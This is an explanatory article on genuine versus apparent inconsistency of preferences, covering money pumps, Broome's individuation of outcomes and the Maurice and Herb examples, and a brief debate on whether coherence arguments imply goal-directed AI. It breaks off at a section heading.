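# Apparent and Genuine Inconsistency of Preference: What an Agent's Conflicting Choices Show

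## Preferences, choices and cyclic trades

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs, wants and choices fit together. An agent is anything that deliberates and acts, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a country. Economists, philosophers and psychologists describe what an agent wants by its preferences, which they infer largely from its choices. This inference is harder when the choices conflict. If someone picks A over B, B over C and then C over A, no single ranking of the three options can explain the choices. Perhaps the person's preferences conflict. But perhaps the options differed from one occasion to the next, or the person had a change of mind or made a slip, and the preferences were consistent all along. The problem is to tell genuine inconsistency, as in the first case, from apparent inconsistency, as in the others.

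### Preference, order and utility

A preference is an agent's ranking of one option against another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls preferences subjective comparative evaluations; they are subjective in that they belong to an agent. An agent has a strict preference for A over B, written A ≻ B, when it ranks A above B. It is indifferent between them, written A ∼ B, when it ranks them equally. Weak preference, written A ≽ B, covers both cases and means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B.

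Two conditions turn a heap of such comparisons into an order. Completeness requires that for any two options the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. This is a stronger demand than it looks, because an agent may be unable to rank two very different things at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of two more people learning to read, set against two more people living to sixty. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. (The formal theory states the condition for weak preference, and the version for strict preference follows from it.)

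A utility function assigns higher numbers to preferred options and equal numbers to equally ranked ones. At this basic level only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 7, 0 describe the same ranking of three options. For any finite set of options, a utility function exists if and only if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

A preference cycle consists of strict preferences for A over B, B over C and C over A, held at the same time over the same options. It is easy to see why no utility function fits one. The function u would have to satisfy

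u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A).

Combining the inequalities gives u(A) > u(A), which is impossible. An agent with such preferences is therefore not maximising any quantity over these three options, whatever scale an observer chooses. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to describe the agent by its goals.

A choice cycle, by contrast, consists of the observed choices of A over B, B over C and C over A, whatever caused them.

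### The money pump

The usual way to show what is wrong with a preference cycle is to describe how a trader could profit from it. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 coin to exchange an item for one it prefers. It starts with A and 10 coins. A trader offers to exchange its A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging 1 coin for each trade.

| Step | Swap | Item held | Coins left |
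|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | A | 10 |
| 1 | A for C | C | 9 |
| 2 | C for B | B | 8 |
| 3 | B for A | A | 7 |

The agent welcomed every swap, and it now has its original item and 3 fewer coins. If nothing changes, the trader can repeat the cycle, and after three full cycles the agent has A and one coin. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with its original item but less money.

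The arithmetic depends on two assumptions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a stamp collector who pays 10 cents a swap. First, the items can be combined with money, so that the agent can compare "C and 9 coins" with "A and 10 coins". Second, each preferred swap is still worth some further payment, however much the agent has already paid. Neither assumption is outlandish. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends the payment by arguing that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, and so should give up something, perhaps very little, to get it. The payment could be any loss the agent cares about, not just money.

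The story behind the argument comes from *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955), in which a cynical department head offers a Mr. S three posts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. Mr. S prefers the full professorship to the associate post because the prestige outweighs a small difference in salary, and he prefers the associate post to the assistant post for the same reason. But he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because a $1,000 difference is enough to outweigh rank. He has a sensible reason for each preference, and the three preferences together form a cycle.

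Davidson and colleagues first object that Mr. S cannot make a rational choice. They take a rational choice from a set to be a choice of some option that the agent ranks below no other, and whichever post Mr. S takes, he prefers another one on offer. They then add bribes to make the problem vivid. The department head notes that Mr. S prefers being an associate professor to being an assistant professor, and lets him have the better post for $25. Mr. S pays another $25 to move up to full professor. The department head then realises that Mr. S would rather be an assistant professor than a full professor, and offers to arrange that too, for a price. If the price is again $25, Mr. S ends up back where he began and $75 poorer. Davidson and colleagues credit the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. The name "money pump" came ten years later.

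### Whether preference cycles are irrational

The story of Mr. S gives his reasons, so readers know that he really has the three preferences and need only ask whether he ought to have them. Observers seldom know this much. Someone who merely watched him hand over the banknotes would first have to ask whether he has those preferences at all. Whether preference cycles are irrational and whether a given choice cycle reveals one are independent questions. They are easy to confuse, partly because, as the chapter *Rationality, Preferences and Utility Theory* observes of economics, many generalisations about how people do choose are also claims about how they ought to choose.

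Money-pump arguments assume that an agent has cyclic preferences and try to show only that the cycle is irrational. The simple version above does this badly because its agent treats each trade as if it were the last. An agent that knows the whole series of offers in advance can reason backwards from the end. At the third swap it would pay to turn B into A, so accepting B at the second swap would leave it with A and 7 coins. It would rather stop with C and 9 coins, so it buys C at the first swap and then refuses to trade. It has paid 1 coin for something it prefers to A, and nobody has exploited it.

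Exploiters can adapt to agents who reason by backward induction. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, described a pump that works on such agents because the trader repeats offers that the agent turns down. However, the agent must keep trusting that it will choose rationally in future, even after it has chosen irrationally, and it is hard to see why rationality would require this. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed this weakness by having the trader ask for the money at the start.

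In their money pump, the agent holds A, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and knows it will get at most three offers. Accepting any offer ends the trading.

1. Pay 1 coin and keep A.
2. If it refused to pay, swap A for B at no charge.
3. If it refused that as well, swap A for C at no charge, or keep A for nothing.

At the last offer the agent would take C, since it prefers C to A. The middle offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. So the opening offer is in effect a choice between B and A with 1 coin less. The agent prefers A to B by more than a coin, so it pays, even though it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. Because the dealing ends with the first choice, the argument needs no assumption about how the agent would think after a mistake. Gustafsson adds that further offers placed before these can raise the price of keeping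 A above $1,000,000, if the agent's preferences stay the same when the same small sum, such as a penny, is added to each option.

The argument needs two more principles to conclude from this loss that the preferences are irrational. First, it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free. Second, if preferences would force an agent into irrationality in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. Given the second principle, the preferences are irrational even if departments seldom conduct business as Mr. S's does, because an agent's rationality does not depend on whom it happens to meet.

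Gustafsson's most disputed premise is that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, and never on the offers it has turned down or the plans it has made. Without this premise, the agent has an obvious way to avoid losing money. It looks at the three offers, sees the trap, decides to refuse them all, and sticks to its decision when offered C. It keeps A and all its coins, and its preferences remain cyclic. Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, develops this objection by drawing on two earlier philosophers. Frederick Schick's agent notices the pattern in its past trades and stops, while Edward McClennen's makes a resolution and later keeps it. Piper argues that an agent that can neither remember nor plan in these ways is not capable of rational choice under any description.

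Later in *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson considers several versions of this way out and rejects each. If the agent refuses C while still preferring C, all things considered, it acts against its own preference and follows a plan that no longer serves anything it wants. If making the plan changes its preferences, so that it now prefers A to C, it has escaped by giving up the cycle, which is what the argument was meant to show it should do. And if it wants to stick to the plan for its own sake, it is letting a past decision influence it like a sunk cost.

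The reply about changed preferences seems right. The reply about sunk costs is weaker because, as Gustafsson acknowledges, it restricts what an agent may rationally care about, whereas purely formal decision theory leaves that to the agent. Someone who minds breaking a resolution will not feel refuted when told that resolutions are sunk costs. The foresight pump therefore makes a strong case against preference cycles for anyone who agrees that the past as such gives no reason to act, and a weaker case for everyone else. Other objections to cycles include Mr. S's inability to choose. Edward, in *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, also recalls the statistician Leonard Savage's remark that finding a cycle in his own preferences gave him much the same discomfort as finding a contradiction in his beliefs. Some philosophers still defend particular cycles as reasonable.

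### Choices as preferences, and choices as evidence

None of this helps us interpret the trades of the man seen handing over banknotes. Whether they reveal a preference cycle depends partly on what a preference is, and there are two main views on that.

On the behavioural view, preferences are patterns of choice. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, and so dispensing with mental states altogether. Economists call this approach revealed preference. One attraction is that anyone can check a claim about preference by watching what the agent chooses. The approach also makes completeness trivial, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in its entry on decision theory, because an agent that has to choose will choose something, and that will count as its preference.

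On the mental view, preferences are states of mind that help to explain choices. Most philosophers and decision theorists now hold some form of this view, though revealed preference still has defenders, especially for use in empirical economics. In Gustafsson's version of the mental view, a preference is a disposition to arrive at a certain mental ranking if one were to compare the two options. The agent needs only a way to produce the ranking on demand, as a pocket calculator produces sums without having them stored.

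On the behavioural view, a preference is a pattern of choice over some period, so a choice cycle within that period is already a preference cycle. If a preference is instead a state of mind, something may come between it and the choice. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, describe how behavioural researchers commonly explain why people choose one of two options in one setting and the other in a different setting. Many of these explanations suppose that the preferences are stable and attribute the reversal to rules of thumb, shifting perceptions or weak self-control, which act between the preference and the choice. The behavioural view rules out such explanations because it does not separate the preference from the choices.

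The same difference underlies a dispute over Mr. S. Gustafsson argued in 2013 that the bribes were unnecessary, because the department head could offer all three posts at once and Mr. S would have to take one when he preferred another. Piper objects that a single choice among the posts yields only one chosen post, which cannot show a cycle, because a cycle requires several choices over time. This objection holds if preferences exist only in choices, which Piper says it assumes. On the mental view, Mr. S can hold all three preferences before anyone offers him anything.

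Piper also counts the 1955 paper as support for revealed preference, which is hard to reconcile with its text. Davidson and colleagues consider identifying preferences with particular choices, but they point out that Mr. S must make his three choices at three different times, and each might come from a momentary ranking that is rational. An observer who identified preferences with choices could then never establish how anyone ranks more than two options. They think it more plausible to treat a preference as a disposition that lasts over a period, with choices as evidence for it. Mr. S's choices are then some evidence that his ranking is irrational, but Davidson and colleagues would reconsider if they learned that he had changed his mind about the first and last posts after his first two choices.

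Treating choices as evidence of preference is the approach that makes sense of the distinction between apparent and genuine inconsistency, and it fits how people ordinarily talk about one another. But evidence can mislead, and somebody has to judge when it does. Davidson later went further than the 1955 paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, in 1976 he compared "prefers" with "longer than". If lengths were not transitive, it would be unclear what measuring them meant, so an interpreter must strive to read "longer than" as transitive, and likewise "preferred to". If this held without exception, every cycle of choices would be a sign that the observer had misdescribed something. The example of Mr. S is a reason not to go that far, because his three preferences are easy to understand, even if they may be foolish.

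### From choice cycle to preference cycle

An observer sees an agent choose A over B, B over C and C over A. If choices are evidence of preferences, the observer must infer that the agent's preferences are also cyclic, and this inference requires five premises.

1. Each option is the same whenever it appears.
2. The agent's wants and information do not change between the choices.
3. The choices are not random slips.
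4. The agent worked out correctly which option it prefers.
5. Each choice expresses a strict preference from one overall ranking.

"Ranking" in the last premise means the agent's all-things-considered comparisons between pairs of options. It does not mean an order from best to worst. An agent with a preference cycle has no such order, so on that reading the premise would rule out the conclusion in advance.

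If all five premises hold, the inference is valid. Each choice expresses a strict preference between the two options on offer (premise 5), and this is the agent's actual preference because the agent neither slipped nor miscalculated (premises 3 and 4). The letters A, B and C stand for the same three things throughout (premise 1). The agent's wants and information stay fixed (premise 2), so it holds all three preferences at once, and together they form a preference cycle.

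Any one of the premises can fail while the others hold. Suppose the full professorship that Mr. S picks over the associate post comes with a year's leave, but the one he turns down for the assistant post does not. He has then compared four jobs, not three, and premise 1 is false. (How finely to divide options is a hard question, since an observer who may redescribe them at will can explain away any cycle.) Or suppose he learns before his last choice that his rent will rise, and salary comes to matter more to him. Then his wants or information have changed, and premise 2 is false. If he means to take the full professorship but signs the wrong contract, he has made a slip, and premise 3 fails. Finally, he might deliberately take the assistant post because he calculates that the extra $1,000 will cover the payments on a house, when in fact it falls short. He did what he intended and had his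 facts right, but he miscalculated, so premise 4 fails.

Premise 5 covers more cases. Mr. S may be indifferent among the three posts and pick one whenever he has to choose. If he tosses a fair coin for each pair, two of the eight equally likely patterns of choice are cycles, so he will look inconsistent a quarter of the time despite having no strict preferences. He may be unable to weigh rank against money. Or he may attend to prestige in one choice and salary in another without forming an overall view.

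A trade in the middle of a series can break premise 5 in a less obvious way, because what the trade shows about the agent's preferences depends on what the agent expects to happen next. The far-sighted agent who bought C for 1 coin and then stopped had turned down B, although it preferred B to C. It refused because it knew that B would lead to a costly repurchase of A. An observer who took the refusal as a preference for C over B would be wrong.

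Payment reduces some of these doubts but not others. Someone who pays $25 to change posts is probably not indifferent between them, so a paid cycle is better evidence of cyclic preferences than an unpaid one. But people also pay after changing their minds or miscalculating. An agent can also have cyclic preferences without making cyclic choices. In the pump that requires payment at the start, an agent with a full preference cycle makes one small payment to keep what it already has, and the trading ends before its choices can form a cycle.

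The five premises define the two kinds of inconsistency. A choice cycle is a genuine inconsistency when all five hold, because the conflict is then in the preferences themselves and remains after the observer has accounted for the options, the circumstances, the agent's information and the agent's errors. It is an apparent inconsistency when at least one premise fails and the preferences behind the choices do not conflict. Both conditions are needed because a failed premise removes the evidence for a preference cycle without proving that there is none. For example, Mr. S might sign the wrong contract and also have cyclic preferences. An observer who knows only about the slip should leave open whether his preferences are cyclic.

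## When the same option is not the same

An observer who infers a preference cycle from a choice cycle has to assume that each option is the same whenever it appears. This assumption is easy to miss because the observer uses the same word for the option each time. But whoever takes one option also refuses the others, and people often care about what they refuse. For example, a person may see staying at home instead of going to a dull party as a different option from staying at home instead of helping a friend in trouble.

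### Polite guests

The best-known examples come from the economist Amartya Sen. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he imagined a dinner guest who can take the last apple in the fruit basket or go without. She goes without, although the apple looks good. If the basket held two apples, she would take one. If x is having nothing, y is the first apple and z is the second, she chooses x when offered x and y, but y when offered x, y and z.

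Her choices violate a standard condition that economists call contraction consistency, which says that someone who chooses an option from a large set should also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it. No utility function over x, y and z fits her choices either, since her first choice requires u(x) > u(y) and her second requires u(y) > u(x). A guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake shows the same pattern of choices. She takes the small slice when the only other one is medium, and the medium slice when there is also a large one.

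Neither guest seems confused, because anyone who knows the relevant manners can see what she is doing. Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without considering something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

These examples are reversals between a smaller and a larger set of options. In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) gives a version, which he credits to Sen, that produces a full choice cycle. A host offers her guest two pieces of fruit and eats whichever one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when the host offers both apples, the guest politely takes the small one.

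The cycle appears only if the observer describes each outcome by what the guest eats. The guest also cares about what the host eats, so a fuller description lists both fruits, with the guest's first. The guest chose (big apple, orange) over (orange, big apple), then (orange, small apple) over (small apple, orange), and then (small apple, big apple) over (big apple, small apple). These six outcomes are all different, so the choices cannot form a cycle.

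### Maurice stays at home

In the fruit example the outcomes differ physically, because the host eats something different. The philosopher John Broome devised a harder case in 1991, in which the only difference is what the agent has refused. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, retells it. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to refuse the mountains and stay in. (Refusing them for Rome strikes him as cultured, so cowardice does not come into it.)

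With H for home, R for Rome and M for the mountains, his preferences are H ≻ R, R ≻ M and M ≻ H, which form a cycle. We can split "home" into two options, H₁ (staying at home having refused Rome) and H₂ (staying at home having refused the mountains).

| Offer | Maurice takes | With one "home" | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home | H ≻ R | H₁ ≻ R |
| Rome or the mountains | Rome | R ≻ M | R ≻ M |
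| The mountains or home | The mountains | M ≻ H | M ≻ H₂ |

The last column gives the ranking H₁ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H₂, which the utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent. Splitting one option is enough to remove the cycle, because a cycle must return to the option where it began, and this ranking begins at H₁ and ends at H₂.

This looks like a good account of Maurice. However, if his preferences are transitive, he must also prefer H₁ to M, and he can never choose directly between those two, because staying at home when he could go to the mountains is H₂. The redescription therefore removes the cycle partly by making one of the crucial comparisons impossible to observe.

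### The emptiness problem

Broome noticed that the same way of redescribing options removes any cycle, whatever the options are and whoever the agent is. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Let A₁ be "A when the alternative is B" and A₂ be "A when the alternative is C". The agent's preferences are now A₁ ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A₂, which contains no cycle.

Filipović illustrates the problem using an investor called Herb, whose only objective is a higher return on his shares. Herb hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could buy Volkswagen, and of buying Volkswagen when he could buy Renault, but he likes Fiat when the alternative is Renault. His preferences seem to form a cycle. Yet if "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, his preferences are as transitive as Maurice's.

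If any difference at all can make one option count as two, no choices can violate transitivity, so requiring an agent to satisfy it rules nothing out. This is the emptiness problem, and it also threatens the distinction between apparent and genuine inconsistency, since every choice cycle would be only apparently inconsistent. To keep the distinction, an observer needs a rule for the individuation of outcomes, that is, for deciding when two outcomes count as the same.

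### Broome's rule

Broome proposed counting two outcomes as distinct only when some difference between them could make it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. Cowardice could be one. If it really is cowardly to refuse the mountains and stay in, then H₂ is a worse outcome than H₁, and Maurice may treat them as distinct. Herb has no justifier for dividing "Fiat" into separate outcomes, because a Fiat share pays the same whichever share he passes up, so his preferences are still cyclic.

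A second version of the rule gives the same result. It lets anyone split outcomes as finely as they like, but requires the agent to be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ in a justifier. Herb must then be indifferent between his two versions of Fiat. But transitivity requires him to prefer one to the other, because he ranks the first above Renault, Renault above Volkswagen, and Volkswagen above the second.

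Broome used this to attack a popular view of rationality. David Hume held that no desire is contrary to reason in itself, not even a preference for the destruction of the whole world over a scratched finger. Many decision theorists accept a moderate form of this view, on which any single preference is permissible and rationality requires only that an agent's preferences be consistent with one another. Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable. If there is no limit on splitting options, every pattern of choices counts as rational. To set a limit, the theorist has to say that Herb may not prefer one version of Fiat to the other, and this rules out a single preference, which the moderate view does not allow.

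The argument is strong, but the rule is hard to apply. Filipović replaces cowardice with a different reason for Maurice to choose the mountains. If he stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after turning down the real ones. Broome's test for a justifier is whether a difference changes how good the outcome is. But to decide whether feeling silly makes the evening worse, we seem to need to know already whether Maurice may reasonably mind it. And if feeling silly counts as a justifier, it is unclear why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat in preference to Volkswagen should not.

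Broome's rule is also meant for judging which preferences are rational, whereas the observer wants to know whether Maurice's preferences conflict. If Maurice really minds feeling silly, they do not conflict, however foolish it is of him to mind. An observer who applied Broome's rule might wrongly conclude that people with odd tastes are inconsistent.

### What matters to the agent

Mamou's reply to Broome suits the observer better. He argues that anyone who applies decision theory assumes that the description of the problem includes everything the agent cares about. For example, a textbook exercise on betting on the colour of a ball lists only sums of money, which describes the bettor's problem correctly only if she does not care about the colour for its own sake.

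On this view, Maurice has to say which one of the two descriptions is complete. If the three destinations capture everything he cares about, his preferences are cyclic and therefore irrational according to decision theory. If he also cares about cowardice, the description with four outcomes is complete and his preferences are transitive. Transitivity therefore rules out some preferences once the description is fixed, but choosing the description requires a separate theory, which Mamou thinks philosophers still need to develop.

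Mamou applies the same reasoning to a 1981 problem from Tversky and Kahneman, in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. People usually prefer a programme that saves 200 of them to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody. But they also prefer a programme with a one-third chance that nobody dies to one in which 400 die. The second pair of programmes is the first pair in different words, so psychologists traditionally treat the answers as inconsistent. Mamou points out that this assumes people care only about the number of lives and see "200 are saved" and "400 die" as the same outcome.

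Filipović objects that Mamou's rule also makes Herb's preferences consistent. Herb cares whether he is passing up Renault or Volkswagen, so the rule treats Fiat as two different options. An agent that ranks an option high in one comparison and low in another will usually have some reason. If that reason is enough to make the option count as two, hardly any cycle will count as genuine. Forbidding differences that consist only in what else was on offer does not help, because Herb might give another reason. He might say that Italian shares will do worse than German ones because of the countries' history in the Second World War, a thought that occurs to him only when he compares Fiat with Volkswagen.

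This last example is less damaging than it looks. Herb's thought about the war is a forecast of what the shares will earn, and a Fiat share will earn the same amount whichever share he refuses. If he expects it to do badly in one comparison and well in another, his beliefs about one outcome conflict, and Mamou's rule gives no reason to split Fiat into two options here. The original Herb, who simply hates certain pairings, is a harder case. Filipović says both that returns are Herb's only objective and that he has these feelings. If returns are all he wants, the feelings distort his choices and there is one Fiat option. If he would give up some money to avoid the feelings, he wants something besides returns, and there are two. His three choices alone do not show which is true.

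In *Rational preference*, Dreier (1996) proposed asking agents to compare outcomes that they could never choose between directly. We could ask Maurice to imagine that staying at home was no more cowardly than it is when he refuses Rome, and to say whether he would then prefer it to the mountains. If he would, he prefers H₁ to M, as transitivity requires. If he would still prefer the mountains, his preferences are intransitive even after the split. Transitivity would then rule out some preferences after all, but only through a comparison that Maurice has to imagine.

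Mamou shows that the observer has to ask the right question. His Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and she loves Rome even more, but she is homesick if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home. Rome is therefore the option that needs splitting in her case. She would fail if asked the question designed for Maurice, since she prefers the mountains to home with or without cowardice, yet her preferences make as much sense as his. An observer must therefore have some idea of the agent's reasons before choosing the question. Filipović adds that Herb could pass the test just by also having the right imaginary preferences, and his actual preferences would look no less circular.

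### Leaving the options whole

Filipović proposes that we stop splitting outcomes. They should be things that an agent can choose or exchange regardless of the other options, such as a trip to Rome or an evening at home. Their history may still matter, since Filipović accepts that a stolen $100 differs from a gift of $100. On this view, cowardice is one of Maurice's reasons for ranking the outcomes, not part of the outcomes. His preferences are cyclic but still rational, because his reasons are sensible. The drawback is that transitivity becomes a requirement of rationality in only some domains.

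Other philosophers have reached similar positions with different arguments. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, argues for several concepts of rationality, and that whether a model should include transitivity depends on the model's purpose. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, also holds that transitivity constrains rational preferences only in some cases.

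Filipović's best argument concerns money pumps. Suppose Maurice holds a ticket to the mountains. He pays a coin to exchange it for Rome, since he prefers R to M, and another to give up Rome and stay at home, since he prefers H₁ to R. The trader then offers him the mountains again. If he refuses, he will be staying at home having refused the mountains (H₂), and he prefers M to H₂. So he pays a third coin and gets his original ticket back. He has lost three coins even though his preferences are transitive under the finer description.

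Broome objects that the trader is being underhanded, because making the last offer turns H₁ into H₂, as if he had stolen Maurice's shirt and sold it back to him. Filipović replies that the trader knows nothing that Maurice does not, and that money pumps can justify transitivity only if transitive agents are safe from them. If Maurice knew that the third offer was coming, he would protect himself by keeping his ticket to Rome and would stop trading. The example weakens payment as evidence of inconsistent preferences, because someone who pays for each of three swaps may have a consistent ranking of four outcomes that an observer has mistaken for three.

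Filipović also doubts that agents like Maurice are in much danger. They can take the first acceptable option, a procedure that Herbert Simon called satisficing, and so never start trading in circles. Filipović cites a 2016 review in which Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig looked at more than 100 studies and found no evidence that people who violate the axioms of rationality get money-pumped. But this may only be because few of them meet a trader who tries to exploit them.

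The coarse description correctly records that Maurice picks home over Rome, Rome over the mountains and the mountains over home. But it leaves out his dislike of cowardice, which is the most useful thing to know about him when predicting whether he would accept a parachute jump. Filipović can include this dislike among Maurice's reasons, though the observer still has to find out what those reasons are, which was also the difficulty with splitting.

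### Whole histories

The emptiness problem has a more general form, which Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used against the claim that any sufficiently intelligent AI system must pursue goals because its choices must be consistent. Let a history h be a record of everything an agent has observed and done so far. Suppose we know which action the agent would take after every possible history. Now define a utility function over histories and actions:

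U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Over ten steps, the agent's actual behaviour earns 10 points. Behaviour that departs from it once earns at most 9. Whatever the agent does, it is therefore maximising U. (If some actions could cut the history short, a departure might pay by gaining extra steps. To prevent this, U can give 0 at every step after the first departure.)

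The construction doesn't require the agent to be clever or to want anything. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates this with a creature that only twitches on the ground. The creature perfectly maximises a utility function that ranks exactly those twitches highest. The agent that trades A for C, C for B and B for A, paying a coin each time, can likewise be maximising a function that ranks this sequence of trades highest. Broome's problem arose from splitting an option according to what the agent refused, whereas this construction splits every option according to the agent's entire history, so no option can appear twice.

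One reply is that consistency rules out some behavior once we assume that the agent wants more of some resource, such as money or energy, and does not care how it is spent. The agent's spending then reveals its other preferences, since it prefers X to Y if it will spend some of the resource to move from Y to X. If it ends with A and 7 coins when it could have had A and 10, it has wasted 3 coins. The assumption excludes Shah's function, because an agent that does not care how its coins are spent cannot value the circular route for its own sake. The assumption is also often reasonable, since even a bacterium has to use its energy efficiently to survive.

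Shah accepts that consistency arguments tell us something about such agents, but argues that the assumption about resources is an extra premise about what the agent wants, which does not follow from consistency alone. EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes the mathematics that usually accompanies the reply. Writers on AI safety often appeal to theorems which supposedly prove that an agent must either be representable as maximising expected utility or risk pursuing a strategy that is dominated by another available one. According to EJT, no such theorems exist. The waste in the simple case of the three lost coins is still obvious without a theorem. But EJT's claim does mean that mathematics gives the resource reply little support, so the reply must rest on evidence that the agent wants the resource and is indifferent to the route.

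Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, doubts that consistency can be applied to behaviour over time. The standard axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single moment, among outcomes of which only one will happen. To apply them to a series of actions, we have to say what the outcomes are. If they are whole histories, Shah's construction shows that no behaviour is inconsistent. The natural alternative is to treat them as states of the world at an instant. An agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco then seems inconsistent, because it has paid $150 to get back to the state it started in.

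Strictly speaking, though, the world has not returned to the same state, because the traveller is older, perhaps sunburnt, and remembers the trip. The world is never in the same state twice, so the emptiness problem arises for states as well. Preferences over instantaneous states also can't capture some ordinary goals. Ngo gives the example of wanting to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment may not contain enough information to determine whether the author has succeeded, since the records from earlier years may be lost or forged. Shah suggested to Ngo the case of a musician who wants to play a whole piece, and would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing that they had played the rest.

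Ngo concludes that calling an agent consistent means something only if we first sort outcomes by the features that humans consider important, and that the judgment then no longer rests on the formal arguments. Ngo thinks it would be better to speak of goal-directed behaviour and admit that this is a subjective notion. In a later note, Ngo stood by the broad thrust of the argument but was no longer confident that the two definitions were useful. It seems right that no theorem can settle which features an observer should use, but the choice is not therefore arbitrary, because the features that matter to a particular agent affect what it does next.

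### Predicting the next choice

This suggests testing any redescription by whether it predicts choices that the observer has not yet seen. If Maurice ranks staying at home low when it would be cowardly, he should also accept an offer of a parachute jump when his only alternative is to stay at home. If he minds looking like a coward more than being one, he should stay at home when nobody will find out about the offer. The description "home when the alternative is the mountains" fits the choices that the observer has already seen, but it doesn't predict what Maurice will do in either of these cases.

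We can test whether Maurice prefers H₁ to M, although he cannot choose between them directly. Let him pick which of two invitations he will receive, one to Rome or one to the mountains, knowing that he can decline either and stay at home. If he picks the invitation to Rome, he will decline it and get H₁. If he picks the other, he will accept it and get M. His pick reveals the preference that Dreier thought he could only imagine, provided he does not think it cowardly to avoid the second invitation. A defender of Maurice could respond to an awkward result by splitting the outcomes again, but would then have to make a further prediction.

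Counting outcomes shows why unrestricted splitting fails the test. Ten options make 45 pairs. If an agent's preferences are transitive and it is never indifferent, a ranking of the ten options determines its choice in every pair, so an observer who has worked out the ranking from some of the choices can predict the rest. If each option becomes a different outcome for each of its nine possible alternatives, there are 90 outcomes, and each of the 45 choices is between two outcomes that appear in no other choice. Seeing 44 of the choices then gives the observer no basis for predicting the last.

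Shah's function has the same defect, since nobody can write it down without first knowing everything the agent would do. Ronny Fernandez makes a related point in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. Every object in the universe perfectly maximises the function that assigns 1 to the actual effects of its behaviour and 0 to all others. But Fernandez argues that if modelling something as a maximiser is a good idea, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the modeller. Modelling the twitching creature this way is not a good idea, because the model doesn't help predict its next twitch.

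The test gives a different result from Broome's in some cases. If Herb turned out to avoid Fiat whenever any German share was available, his dislike would predict what he would do when offered BMW. The observer should then accept that Fiat is two different options for him, however silly his reason, and that his cycle is only apparent. If his feelings about each new pair of shares followed no pattern, there would be no basis for splitting Fiat, and his cycle might be genuinely inconsistent. The observer still couldn't be sure, because a failed prediction may mean only that he has picked the wrong feature, and the other premises of the inference could also be false. He may try another feature, but he has to pick it before seeing Herb's next choice, because some feature will always fit the choices already made.

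## When the agent changes between choices

Even if an observer has settled what the options are, the agent may change over the course of three choices. Someone who turns down a job abroad in spring and pays to get it back in autumn may have fallen into debt over the summer. That is a change of state, which can be financial or bodily, like hunger. The person may instead have learned that the city is pleasant, which is a change of information. Or they may have stopped caring about living near their family, which is a change in what they ultimately want, meaning what they want for its own sake. Any of these changes can produce a cycle of choices even if the agent's preferences were never cyclic.

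### One utility function, three states

A fixed utility function can assign different numbers to the same option in different states. Suppose a diner prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee right after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. The following utilities would explain these choices.

| State | Lamb | Ice cream | Coffee | Offer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
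| Before dinner | 10 | 6 | 3 | Lamb or ice cream | Lamb |
| Just after dinner | 1 | 6 | 4 | Ice cream or coffee | Ice cream |
| A few minutes later | 1 | 2 | 5 | Coffee or lamb | Coffee |

The choices form a cycle, but each row ranks the three dishes transitively. The function that assigns the numbers stays the same and only the diner's state changes, so her preferences are state-dependent.

An observer could describe "lamb when hungry" and "lamb when full" as different options, much as Maurice's staying at home became two options. But hunger is easier to study than cowardice, because an experimenter can feed the agent and see whether its choices change as predicted.

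Changes in wealth can also affect preferences. A trader who charges for each swap makes the agent poorer before the next offer. Small payments will rarely matter, but large ones could change the agent's preferences during the trades that are supposed to reveal them.

### Jays and starlings

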